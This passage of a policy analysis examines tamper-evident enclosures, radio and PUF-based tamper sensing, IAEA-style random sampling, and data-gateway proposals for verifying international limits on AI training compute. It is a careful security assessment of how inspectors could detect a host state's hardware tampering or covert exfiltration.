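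The early end of that schedule, April 2026, has passed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated the feasibility of tamper-evident chips as high, but gave a slightly less optimistic timeline of one to five years for a package of seals, video surveillance and possibly remote checks. It predicted that the enclosure would be one of the main difficulties in the full flexHEG design. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still listed tamper protection for processor cores and memory as a requirement, and warned that hardware security features take years to develop. At least one start-up, TamperSec, is working on enclosures for AI hardware. There seems to be no published test of a tamper-evident enclosure on a working AI accelerator, so the nearest evidence comes from other computers.

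### Detecting intruders by radio

A metal computer case reflects radio waves, so a signal from one antenna inside it reaches another by many paths. A metal object pushed into the case changes those paths. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, used this effect to detect needles. They measured the signal's strength at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz and compared each measurement *a* with a reference *b* for the same frequency, recorded before any tampering, by calculating 1 − 2*ab*/(*a*² + *b*²). The result is 0 when the strengths are equal and approaches 1 as they diverge. The system averages the results and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

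In an empty metal box, the method detected needles 0.1 millimetres wide once they were inserted at least 16 millimetres. The researchers then put antennas in a working server and drilled a grid of holes in its lid. Heat and fans also change the signal, so the researchers took 300 measurements of the server in normal use and discarded the 30 per cent of frequencies that varied most. For the next test, a robot pushed a needle through the holes for ten days while the server alternated between idling and full load.

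In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues (2025) made the task harder. They used a thinner needle and inserted it half as deep. They also measured a band only 20 megahertz wide, because radio regulations may not allow a sensor to use several gigahertz. They mounted a panel of 64 small reflectors inside a desktop computer and switched the reflectors to change the paths of the radio waves, looking for a setting that reduced the effect of the fan's movement.

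| Test | False alarms | Needle insertions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Running server, laboratory analyser, 1 mm needle | 0% | 1–3% |
| Running server, radios costing under $5 each, 1 mm needle | 0% | 8–23% |
| Desktop, 0.3 mm needle, fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Same, fan on, threshold unchanged | 83% | 7% |
| Same, fan on, threshold raised | 0% | 77% |
| Same, fan on, reflectors tuned, threshold unchanged | 2.4% | 20% |
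| Same, fan on, reflectors tuned, threshold reset | 0% | 23% |

The table shows zero false alarms in those tests because the researchers set the threshold just high enough that none of their measurements of the untouched machine would exceed it. A longer trial might produce some. The laboratory analyser needed about 2.5 seconds for each averaged measurement, which would allow about 35,000 comparisons a day per sensor. With a sensor in each of 10,000 trays, a false-alarm rate of one in a million comparisons would still produce about 350 alarms a day. A practical system would have to require several alarms in a row, or support from another sensor, before it called an inspector.

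The count of misses in the server test excludes about 50 of the 170 positions where the robot could insert a needle, because the antennas didn't cover those parts of the case well. Radio fields are also weak near the walls, so an intruder might reach the underside of a circuit board mounted close to the bottom of the case undetected. Staat and colleagues tested only metal needles, and they suggest that a plastic one carrying a very thin wire might be harder to detect. They also drilled the holes in advance, so the test left out a noisy and difficult part of a real attack.

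They assumed that an intruder could not predict how a needle would change the signal. That assumption is weak in a data centre, where the host owns thousands of identical trays and can practise on one. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues considered an attacker who has learned the needle's effect from a replica and transmits a signal that cancels it. This worked when the reflectors stayed fixed. When the reflectors changed to secret random settings, the attacker could cancel only the average effect, and the system missed fewer than 10 per cent of insertions if it used a 320-megahertz band.

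Liquid cooling should help, because Rubin trays have no fans to disturb the radio signal. But temperature would still vary with the workload, and both experiments used fan-cooled machines. Radio sensing also suits repairs, because technicians can open the case, replace a part and record a new reference instead of replacing a torn foil. However, any implant in the case at that point would become part of the new reference, so the inspector would have to watch the repair.

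### Enclosures that generate a key

A radio sensor has to run continuously, which is difficult for hardware that spends weeks in transit or storage. Staat and colleagues treat any loss of power as a loss of integrity, since someone could have altered the sensor while it was off.

Another kind of enclosure can be safely switched off. Its wall contains a foil of fine crossing electrodes, and tiny manufacturing differences give each crossing a slightly different capacitance, or ability to hold electric charge. When the device starts, a circuit inside measures these differences and calculates a cryptographic key from them. Engineers call such a source of keys a physical unclonable function, or PUF. Drilling through the foil changes the measurements, so the circuit cannot calculate the correct key and the device cannot sign the inspector's next request. Johnston's anti-evidence seals work similarly,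 but they have to store their secret, while this enclosure recreates its key from the foil each time it starts.

*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) studies foils for circuit boards. One is an envelope of 18.5 by 9 centimetres that yields 128 capacitance values. Its electrodes are 0.1 millimetres wide and 0.1 millimetres apart, so a drill 0.3 millimetres across destroys at least two electrodes.

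Heat changes the capacitance too. On the researchers' scale, ordinary measurement noise has a standard deviation of 129 points. Warming the foil from 20 to 60 °C moved most values by up to 700 points and a few by as much as 1,500. An earlier design sorts the values into bands 500 points wide to calculate the key, so heat alone could push a value across three bands. Software has to correct these errors, or the system would mistake heat for tampering. But if the software corrects too much, it will also correct the changes caused by drilling, and an intruder could still get the key.

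Garb and colleagues tried to solve the problem with a "wiretap" code, which lets someone with a clear line recover a message while an eavesdropper on a noisier line learns almost nothing. The intact foil serves as the clear line, even when it is warm, and the drilled foil serves as the noisy one. In simulations, their code gave 100 bits of security, so an intruder who drilled into the enclosure would still need about 2^100 guesses to find the key.

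Such an enclosure must also produce the right key almost every time. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (Maringer and Hiller, 2025) gives a target of at most one failure in a million starts, or one in a billion. If each of 10,000 trays started once a day, the looser target would mean three or four false alarms a year, and the stricter one about one every 270 years. These rates are based on design targets, whereas the radio tests counted false alarms and missed attacks on working machines.

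Maringer and Hiller also calculated how many measuring cells the foil needs. In one practical case, 128 bits of security required at least 459. They proved that some earlier schemes could not reach their intended security without leaking information about the key. With 1,400 cells, the foil could be secure if the attack destroyed 18 per cent of them, or 36 per cent if the intruder could read the surviving cells very precisely. Garb and colleagues' envelope has only 128 cells, although they aimed for a lower level of security and made different assumptions.

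An accelerator tray would need a much larger foil, since one face of the tray has about 20 times the area of one face of that envelope. Pipes and thick bundles of data connections would also have to pass through the foil. A laser can make holes much narrower than 0.3 millimetres. To protect against such holes, Garb and colleagues rely on a thick casing and the difficulty of getting a probe through. If the device calculated its key only at start-up, it would not detect a break-in during a training run that lasts months, so it would have to repeat the measurement or use a separate sensor while running. Any repair inside the tray might require fitting a new foil and registering a new key, which is another reason to keep the sealed unit small.

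### What an intact enclosure cannot show

A seal cannot reveal whether someone altered a chip before the inspector sealed the enclosure. An inspector can weigh and assay the contents of a drum before sealing it, but has no comparable test for a rack with about 1,300 chips. Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to check for counterfeits and tampering before the components enter a secure site. This is hardest for a retrofit, because the host may have had the accelerators for years.

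The software on an AI accelerator can change while its enclosure stays sealed. To detect this, an inspector might rely on attestation, in which a processor uses a key stored in its hardware to sign a statement of what software it is running. In 2025 researchers used physical access to break this protection on commercial processors from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. According to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), cloud customers can't tell whether a server that sends a valid attestation is in a reputable data centre or in an attacker's basement.

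A tamper-evident enclosure would help here, because an attacker who needs to touch the hardware would have to break in first. Attestation would provide evidence about the software, which the enclosure does not. But the two protect each other only after the enclosure is sealed. A host that had copied a processor's key beforehand could keep signing false statements on another machine while the original remained in an intact enclosure. The inspector would need new keys, generated inside the sealed enclosure, and some assurance that the old ones were no longer accepted.

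Attestation also has limits unrelated to physical access. Petrie and Aarne note that researchers sometimes find serious flaws in these protections that an attacker can exploit without touching the hardware. Even if every program is genuine and authorised, an attacker may be able to leak data by combining permitted operations, and Thiergart and colleagues say current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this.

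An accelerator can also leak information through an undamaged enclosure. Electronics give off radio waves, and the power they draw varies with the work they do. Someone outside might use these signals to learn about a secret model or work out a signing key. Thiergart and colleagues call for shielded racks and filtered power lines around the most sensitive systems. The danger depends partly on how close the attacker can get. Maringer and Hiller consider it infeasible to extract secrets from the power supply if the attacker can reach only the supply for a whole circuit board, where the signals of many components mix. The IAEA doesn't have this problem with a drum, because inspectors are entitled to know everything they can learn from its radiation.

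The largest difference is that an intact seal does not show how an accelerator was used. A drum with an intact seal still holds its uranium, but an accelerator can spend three months on a forbidden training run without anyone touching its enclosure. The inspector therefore needs some other measurement of the work, such as the guarantee processor's count of operations, readings of power and network traffic, or a repeat of part of a declared run. The enclosure makes measurements taken inside it harder to falsify.

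The exception is hardware that is not running. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a control regime in which the host switches off accelerators if inspectors cannot verify how it uses them, and inspectors then check continuously that the accelerators stay off. The host could unplug them and put them in a sealed crate, which would need no coolant, cables or repairs. Losing the use of them would be expensive for the host, but the inspector could rely on the crate almost as much as on a sealed drum of uranium, because an unplugged accelerator in an unopened crate cannot have computed anything.

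## Whether imperfect seals can protect a large cluster

Few states would agree to leave most of their accelerators unplugged in sealed crates. Those still in use would run inside enclosures that a capable state could probably open. Petrie and Aarne argue that such enclosures may still be good enough, because a host might defeat one unnoticed but would probably struggle to defeat those around a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators.

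The argument depends on five premises. A serious violation must require altering many accelerators. Inspectors must examine enclosures chosen at random and have a real chance of recognising an altered one. Their mistakes must be independent, so that an attack that fools one check does not automatically fool the next. They must also discover the tampering before the host has got what it wanted. Petrie and Aarne offer no calculation, but nuclear inspectors have a formula for the same kind of problem.

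### How many enclosures to check

IAEA inspectors can't measure every drum in a large store, so they measure a random sample. The IAEA's glossary gives this formula for the sample size:

n = N(1 − b^(1/r))

N is the number of items in the store, r is the number that someone has altered, and b is the accepted chance of missing all r. If inspectors check n items, each altered item has a chance of n/N of being in the sample. The chance of missing all of them is therefore roughly (1 − n/N)^r, and setting this equal to b gives the formula. The approximation is close. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, show that it never leads to more than three unnecessary checks in cases relevant to safeguards.

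A 1982 IAEA manual applies the formula to a store of 12,000 items, each containing 20 kilograms of uranium. A thief who wanted 1,500 kilograms would have to empty at least 75 of them. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 75, inspectors must check 470 items. The manual assumes that the thief empties as few items as possible, because each extra one raises the risk of getting caught.

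For a forbidden training run, r would be the number of operations in the run divided by the number that one accelerator can perform between inspections. At 10^15 operations a second, an accelerator performs about 7.8 × 10^21 in 90 days, so a run of 10^26 operations would need about 12,900 altered accelerators. If accelerators were ten times as fast, the same run would need only about 1,300. Inspectors would therefore have to raise their sample sizes as accelerators became faster.

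Suppose a host has altered 1,000 of the 100,000 accelerators in a cluster, and inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of missing them all. The formula gives about 299, so they need to check 300 enclosures, or 0.3 per cent of the cluster. If they accepted a 10 per cent chance of a miss, as in the IAEA's usual "high" verification level, they would need only 230 checks.

The host would gain nothing by spreading the altered accelerators across sites. If the cluster occupied five equal data centres, inspectors could check 60 enclosures at each. The host would have about a 5 per cent chance of escaping detection whether it altered 1,000 accelerators at one site or 200 at each.

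### When inspectors overlook tampering

The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every altered item they examine. The IAEA's glossary classes a seal check as a yes-or-no test and notes that statisticians often assume such tests are error-free to simplify the calculation. That assumption is unsafe for seals because a skilled attacker tries to leave no visible sign of tampering.

If inspectors recognise a fraction p of the altered enclosures they examine, the chance of missing them all becomes (1 − pn/N)^r. In the example, 300 checks would detect at least one altered enclosure 93 per cent of the time if p were 90 per cent, but only 26 per cent of the time if it were 10 per cent. Inspectors could make up for the lower rate by doing about 3,000 checks, still only 3 per cent of the cluster. The table shows how many checks they would need for a 95 per cent chance of detection.

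| Altered accelerators among 100,000 | Checks needed if inspectors recognise all tampering | Checks needed if they recognise 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95,000 | Impossible; checking everything gives 10 per cent |
| 10 | About 25,900 | Impossible; checking everything gives 65 per cent |
| 100 | About 2,950 | About 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 300 | About 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 300 |

Even a 26 per cent chance of detection might deter some hosts. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, borrows a rule from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the expected gain. The penalty would have to be nearly four times the gain if the chance of detection were 26 per cent, but only slightly larger than the gain if it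 were 93 per cent. If the gain is a decisive lead in AI, other states may be unable to impose a penalty four times as large.

### False alarms

In the IAEA's sampling plan, a single altered item counts as detection, which keeps the sample small. This rule works badly if inspectors often suspect untouched enclosures. If they suspected 1 per cent of untouched enclosures, 300 checks would produce three false alarms on average, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one. An honest host would then set off an alarm about as often as one that had altered 1,000 accelerators. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 300 checks to 1 per cent, inspectors could suspect only about one untouched enclosure in 30,000.

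More checks also produce more false alarms. If inspectors recognised 10 per cent of tampering and made 3,000 checks, they would find three altered enclosures on average. If they also wrongly suspected one untouched enclosure in 1,000, they would raise about three false alarms. A cheating host would therefore cause about six alarms and an honest one about three, but both counts vary too much by chance for inspectors to tell the hosts apart by counting alarms.

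A second, more careful examination of each suspect enclosure would reduce false accusations. If it wrongly condemned only one in 100 of the untouched enclosures it covered, inspectors would make a false accusation about once in every 33 rounds of 3,000 checks. The second examination might involve opening an accelerator that had run a secret model, so the two sides would need to agree on the terms beforehand. Cankaya wants them to agree on a series of increasingly intrusive steps that ends with a judgment of whether the anomaly came from error or malice. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation, but a host that could explain away every anomaly would have less to fear from cheating.

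### The same cluster in sealed racks

The argument is weaker if each enclosure holds a whole rack. The 100,000 accelerators would fill 1,389 racks of 72, and a host could reach 1,000 of them by opening 14 racks. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those 14, inspectors would have to check 268 racks, or 19 per cent of the total. At about 9 square metres per rack, that is about 2,400 square metres of wall to examine.

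If inspectors recognised 90 per cent of the altered racks they examined, those 268 checks would have a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one. If they recognised 10 per cent, the chance would fall to 24 per cent, and checking every rack would raise it only to 77 per cent. Each false alarm would also cast doubt on 72 accelerators.

Sealed trays of four accelerators avoid most of this problem. The host would have to open 250 of the 25,000 trays, and inspectors would need 298 checks, almost the same number as for individually sealed chips. Sampling works well when the host has to hide many separate breaches, so putting more chips in each enclosure reduces some of the protection that a large cluster provides.

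### When one attack works on every enclosure

A class break is an attack that, once developed, succeeds against every device of the same design. It undermines the premise that inspectors' mistakes are independent. The IAEA's glossary makes a similar distinction between random error, which repeated measurements reduce, and systematic error, which they don't reduce because it affects every measurement in the same way.

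A recognition rate of 10 per cent could therefore mean two things. If inspectors have an independent one-in-ten chance of recognising each altered enclosure they check, 3,000 checks will detect the tampering 95 per cent of the time. But the figure might instead mean that there is a one-in-ten chance that the inspection method can reveal this attack at all. In that case the chance of detection can't exceed 10 per cent, even if inspectors check all 100,000 enclosures.

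Class breaks are a realistic danger for seals, since Johnston and Garcia knew of no way to detect some of their team's defeats. Cankaya points out that a host could also rehearse attacks in secret on replicas and use only those that proved reliable. Inspectors who recognise 90 per cent of the attacks in a varied test might therefore recognise none of those a real host would use.

A relatively small group can sometimes carry out a large deception. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees worked on modifications that let cars wrongly pass their tests. Once the engineers had developed the trick, the company could repeat it in many cars. Physical tampering takes work on each device, but technicians could follow a tested procedure. Petrie and Aarne also think a state might assign hundreds of specialists to a covert operation.

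Mixing several enclosure designs in one cluster would give limited protection. With four designs in equal numbers, a host that could defeat only one would still have 25,000 accelerators to choose from, about twice the 12,900 in the earlier example. Putting two different kinds of seal on every enclosure would give better protection, because the host would have to defeat both each time.

Inspectors could also send a few enclosures to a laboratory. The IAEA already divides some of its samples among two or three methods and uses the most precise one on only a few items. Suppose a laboratory examination detects 90 per cent of tampering and a quick look detects 10 per cent. Thirty laboratory examinations would then have a 24 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 altered enclosures, close to the 26 per cent chance from 300 quick looks. The laboratory might also detect an attack that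 no quick look could reveal.

### When a few accelerators are enough

It is reasonable to assume that a violation involving a large training run needs many altered accelerators, but Aarne and Petrie do not assume this of every violation. Someone could break rules on deploying or fine-tuning a model (adjusting a finished model with further training) by compromising only a few accelerators, though large-scale violations would need more. Stealing a model might take only one compromised accelerator, and inspectors who made 300 random checks and recognised tampering 90 per cent of the time would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it.

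One altered accelerator might also affect the evidence from many others. Petrie and Aarne describe a network design in which each guarantee processor encrypts its outgoing data with a single temporary key and shares that key with every device that receives the data. Anyone who broke into one receiving device could use its keys to read or forge messages from all the devices that send to it. If the devices added up their operation counts through such messages, a host might be able to falsify the total for a large job without altering every accelerator in it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally sign a digest of its earlier messages with its permanent private key, which would expose forgeries. The number of accelerators a host must alter to commit a violation therefore depends on the software and network as well as the amount of computation.

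### Choosing at random and arriving in time

Random selection works only if inspectors can examine whatever they select. Petrie and Aarne warn that a company might tamper only with devices that it could plausibly report as "lost" or unavailable. If 5 per cent of the accelerators in the example failed each year, the host could hide 1,000 altered accelerators among 5,000 genuine failures. They would require the host to dispose of failed devices verifiably, for instance by sending them to a trusted facility for destruction. Inspectors could also count any accelerator that the host failed to present as altered.

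The host could hide tampering in routine repairs. With sealed trays, 5,000 repairs a year would mean opening about 14 trays a day. A host could reach 1,000 accelerators by tampering during 250 of these repairs, which would take about 18 days. Cameras would show technicians removing trays at the normal rate. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that devices log when they are switched off and that the host explain each gap, but the host could truthfully cite a genuine repair.

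The host must not learn which enclosures will be inspected in time to replace any it has altered. Under its standard agreement, INFCIRC/153, the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection where plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent is present, and a week's notice elsewhere. It may also carry out some routine inspections without notice. At some uranium enrichment plants, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice under rules that protect sensitive details of the process. This seems a useful precedent for data centres, whose owners also have trade secrets.

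For some inspections at fuel fabrication plants, the IAEA chooses the date at random, and operators send their operating data to an electronic "mailbox" in near real time. A data centre operator could report each repair the same way, so that it could not rewrite the repair log after learning of an inspection.

Inspectors may still arrive too late. Suppose a forbidden run takes 30 days and inspectors make all 300 checks on a fixed day each quarter. A host that starts the day after they leave will finish about two months before they return. If the altered enclosures are still there, inspectors have a good chance of detecting the tampering, but the host will already have its model. If inspectors spread the 300 checks at random over the quarter, about 100 would fall within the run. With a recognition rate of 90 per cent, those 100 checks would have about a 60 per cent chance of detecting the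 tampering before the run ended. Smaller, more frequent samples give earlier warning for the same number of checks, though inspectors would have to travel more or stay on site.

### What each altered device costs the host

Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably compromise the best current enclosures, and that the cost of compromising each additional device is hard to estimate. The large-fraction argument could still hold, because even after a state had spent heavily on developing an attack, altering thousands of devices would be slow and conspicuous if each one took days of skilled work. The argument therefore depends heavily on this uncertain cost per device.

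If each alteration took eight hours on a specialised machine, a host with ten machines running 20 hours a day could alter 25 accelerators a day. At that rate, 1,000 would take 40 days and 12,900 would take about 17 months. Inspectors would have that time to find the first altered ones. But if an alteration took 1.4 minutes, the average for the conventional seals that the Los Alamos team defeated, one person could finish 1,000 in about 23 hours. An AI enclosure should be much harder to defeat than those seals, but nobody has shown how much harder.

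Failed attempts could also expose the host. If four alterations in five succeeded, the host would ruin 250 accelerators to obtain 1,000 working ones. Petrie and Aarne propose that accelerators should frequently send an "all OK" signal and that inspectors should investigate any that stop. At the assumed failure rate of 5 per cent a year, the cluster would normally lose about 1,230 accelerators in 90 days, so another 250 would raise losses by a fifth. Inspectors who knew the normal rate well should notice the increase. If 99 per cent of alterations succeeded, the host would lose only about ten accelerators, too few to stand out.

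Ordinary faults can hide a good deal of tampering. Petrie and Aarne report that Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 accelerators had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta traced 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems.

### Measurements that would settle the argument

In the 1970s an IAEA advisory group faced a similar lack of numbers. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group identified four goals that needed figures, and in 1977 it proposed provisional values for them: the significant quantity of material, the detection time, the detection probability and the false-alarm probability. The large-fraction argument needs the same four figures for AI, except that the number of altered accelerators a violation requires would replace the quantity of material. Each kind of violation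 would need its own set.

Testers could measure the recognition rate fairly cheaply by altering 29 enclosures, mixing them with untouched ones, and asking ordinary inspectors to find them. If the inspectors found all 29, the testers could be 95 per cent confident that the recognition rate was at least 90 per cent. This result would apply only to the attack tested, so the testers should use the best attack they could develop after practising on replicas. They should also report each attack separately, because an average could hide a class break.

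The false-alarm rate would take much more work to measure. To show with the same confidence that inspectors wrongly suspect no more than one untouched enclosure in 30,000, they would need about 90,000 checks without a false alarm. The enclosures would have to be on working accelerators, because heat, vibration and repairs are likely to cause many of the false alarms. A two-stage inspection would reduce the number of checks needed, because inspectors could measure each stage's error rate separately, provided that errors at one stage did not make errors at the other more likely.

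The least certain figure is the time and money needed to alter each further device. Johnston and Garcia want test reports to separate the time and money spent on devising and practising an attack from those spent on carrying it out. For a large cluster, testers should then alter perhaps 100 enclosures and record how long the hundredth took, what equipment it needed and how many accelerators they ruined in total. If the hundredth still took days and inspectors could usually recognise the result, a host that wanted to avoid detection would have little reason to tamper with thousands. A larger cluster would offer no extra protection if the hundredth took minutes and left no trace that inspectors could find.

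## How much proposed AI inspection systems rely on seals

Nobody has measured how hard an AI enclosure would be to defeat, so it matters how much of an inspection system would fail if its enclosure were defeated. In the flexHEG design, nearly all of the system would fail, because the enclosure protects the signing key. Most other proposals rely less on seals, and two designs from 2026 do not depend on a processor that both states would have to trust.

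### Seals as an aid to inspectors

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years. It adds that seals and cameras only help to detect violators, so an agreement would also need a way to enforce its rules. The report describes two ways to keep track of accelerators. In the simpler one, states declare their data centres, inspectors check a random sample of the accelerators, and cameras and perimeter checks show that none has left. States could start this at once if they were willing to admit inspectors. In the other, each chip uses a private key to prove its location. This method would take at least two years to make secure.

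If a host defeated the seals or cameras in the simpler system, inspectors could count the accelerators again, much as they would remeasure a drum of uranium. The theft of a private key would be harder to fix. The thief could use the key to make another chip pass for the missing one, and inspectors who saw only valid signatures wouldn't know they needed to recount.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also by MIRI researchers, includes a full draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the banned amount. Every broken accelerator would count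 as working until inspectors had overseen its destruction, so a host could not hide altered accelerators by reporting them as failures.

The draft lists several methods for checking what accelerators do, including resident inspectors, "tamper-proof cameras", measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's cameras as a precedent, but the housings of those cameras indicate tampering and do not prevent it. The treaty would not depend heavily on cameras at first, because Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to stay on site as well. They think current technology probably has flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring.

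As in Koopmanschap and Barten's regime, the host would have to switch off any accelerators whose use inspectors could not verify, and seals are well suited to showing that they stay off. In sensitive facilities, the draft allows more automated monitoring and gives foreign inspectors less access. Inspectors might therefore rely more on cameras and seals at a military data centre than at a commercial one, although the military centre's owner would have more to hide and probably more skill at defeating them.

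### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six layers of evidence, each of which could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. The first layer uses security features inside the chips to keep traces of what they have run. The second intercepts the data that chips exchange. For the third, inspectors would rerun part of the declared work and use power meters or similar sensors to check that the declared work accounts for everything the hardware did. The remaining three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

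All the technical layers need physical protection, although Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent. The first needs tamper-proofing inside the chips, the second needs computing clusters that both states can physically secure, and the third needs tamper-proof server enclosures. They list all three needs among the unsolved problems. A host that learned to open such hardware without leaving a trace might weaken all three layers at once. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

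A whistleblower could report a violation even if the host defeated the enclosure. Whistleblower programmes also need little preparation, but their value depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. If, for illustration, each participant independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 10 per cent with ten participants and 87 per cent with 200. Even imperfect seals could help if they forced the host to employ many technicians to open enclosures.

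*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares 20 mechanisms and rates how close each is to use. It rates physical inspection as ready now. The flexHEG design, on-chip counting of operations and off-switches built into chips all need more research, although they would be the most useful for a treaty. Ansari estimates that developing and widely deploying the most critical mechanisms will take six to eight years or more. The ratings are one author's judgement of the published literature, so they are best read as a rough ordering.

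None of the taxonomy's 20 entries is a seal. Ansari notes that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. The IAEA fills that gap with seals and cameras, but the taxonomy doesn't rate them separately and instead uses tamper evidence as the standard for other hardware. In Ansari's view, the hardware need not withstand a state's best laboratory, provided that an attack leaves evidence for inspectors to find. Ansari also considers it economically implausible for a state to alter thousands of chips one at a time. This argument resembles Petrie and Aarne's about large clusters and depends on the same unmeasured cost per device. Ansari is more worried about a flaw planted at the factory, because it would affect a whole production run.

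### Recording the traffic

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes "digital perimeters" that would make a fixed record of a cluster's traffic. If such a perimeter worked, a broken seal on one accelerator would matter much less, because a forbidden computation is of little use to the host if the results can't leave the building.

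*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea by proposing a gateway for every data link between a data centre and the outside world. The design is meant to avoid any processor that both states would have to trust. The paper bases this choice on a survey, *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan and colleagues, 2026), which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against sabotage of a chip by a highly capable adversary.

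Data leaving the cluster first pass through a device called an active warden, which overwrites parts of each packet's header where the host could hide a message, such as padding bits. Some of these fields have to be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack the connection, so the warden fills them with random numbers. To generate these, the host's machine and the inspector's machine each commit to a number before seeing the other's and then combine the two, so neither side can choose the result. The warden also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which makes it much harder to encode a message in the time between packets.

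A processor that the inspector trusts then hashes each group of packets and sends the inspector only the hashes, while the host keeps the data. The inspector can later challenge the host to supply the data behind a particular hash to a secure computing facility, where machines repeat the computation and compare the output. The inspector never sees the data, but if the host has altered them, they won't match the hash.

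The host needs to know that the inspector's processor sends out only hashes. An optical splitter copies the processor's output to the host, which calculates the same hashes and compares them. The host also re-times the output, in case the processor has hidden a message in the signal's timing. A second splitter lets the inspector check that the host has not changed the hashes on the way. As in Simmons's chain of signing modules, each side has to trust only its own electronics, plus some optical parts simple enough for both to examine.

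The gateway is meant to trap the results of a forbidden computation but does not stop the computation itself. The host might still smuggle results out in a model's ordinary answers, because inspectors who repeat the work may have to tolerate small differences in the output. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this tolerance could hide about 0.1 bits of data per token, the fragment of text that a model produces at each step. If 200,000 accelerators each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the host could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days.

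Repeating the computation exactly would close that channel. The host could still signal by faking hardware failures, but only at an estimated rate of about a kilobit a day. Sending a terabyte this way would take some 20 million years, though a set of coordinates or a yes-or-no answer could be sent within a day. The gateway therefore looks much better at stopping the theft or export of models than at stopping secret work whose result is very short.

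The design still needs a practical test. A software simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled about 39 megabits a second, but a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built active wardens that work at that speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months.

### From the chip to the perimeter

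Cankaya's wider system for low-trust verification places similar taps on groups of a few hundred accelerators and adds a secure room for checking the records. The room would hold at least three small clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. All of them would receive the same data, and their results must match before any result leaves the room. Each side could use untrusted accelerators to repeat the heavy calculations. A simpler trusted computer would hide the host's claimed answer from these accelerators until they had produced their own, then compare the two, so an accelerator could match the claim only by doing the calculation.

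In an optional test for hidden data in a server's memory, the inspector fills the memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it. A server can read its own memory in about 0.1 microseconds but needs one or two microseconds to fetch data from another server. A slow reply would suggest that something else was occupying the space. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can detect this difference.

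Seals play a minor part in this plan. Cankaya calls them a helpful layer but doubts that anyone will soon, if ever, have full assurance against tampering by a highly capable state. Guards, cameras and sensors would therefore monitor the equipment continuously, recording who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. They would also watch the taps' cables and the outer perimeter, and raise an alarm if the servers gave off suspicious radio signals or sound. Inspectors would make random checks of the optical parts, the sensors and any seals.

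The gateway depends just as heavily on the security of the site. Cankaya and colleagues assume that physical monitoring rules out every other route for data, but they leave that monitoring to others. An undeclared cable, a hidden transmitter or a signal sent along the power lines would bypass the gateway. A technician could also carry data past it on a memory card, since a card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. With either system, inspectors would spend less effort checking whether anyone has opened an accelerator and more checking whether anything has left the building unrecorded.

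That could reduce the work, because a cluster of 100,000 accelerators in groups of 300 would have about 330 groups, few enough for inspectors to check every tap. Technicians could also replace a failed part without destroying the record of past traffic, although inspectors would need to know that the new part contained no transmitter. But one unnoticed cable might carry the whole cluster's results, and random sampling is poor at finding a single breach. Inspectors would have to monitor the perimeter all the time, on the host's territory.

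They would probably need enclosures as well, because blocking radio signals takes some kind of shielding. Cankaya's open research problems include tamper-evident enclosures that could be mass-produced and retrofitted to existing data centres. Existing shielded rooms are designed for near-perfect secrecy and are unsuitable for large-scale use. Cankaya also leaves open how to install and power the taps securely. Seals and metal conduit, which the IAEA uses for its own cables, might help with both.

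One reader of Cankaya's draft objected that exact repetition would force operators to freeze all their software, which would drive serious work onto unmonitored hardware. Cankaya replied that widely used software for running finished models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for running models but not for training them. Another reader pointed out that the system fails if a state can build a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Cankaya agreed, and treats that as a separate problem.

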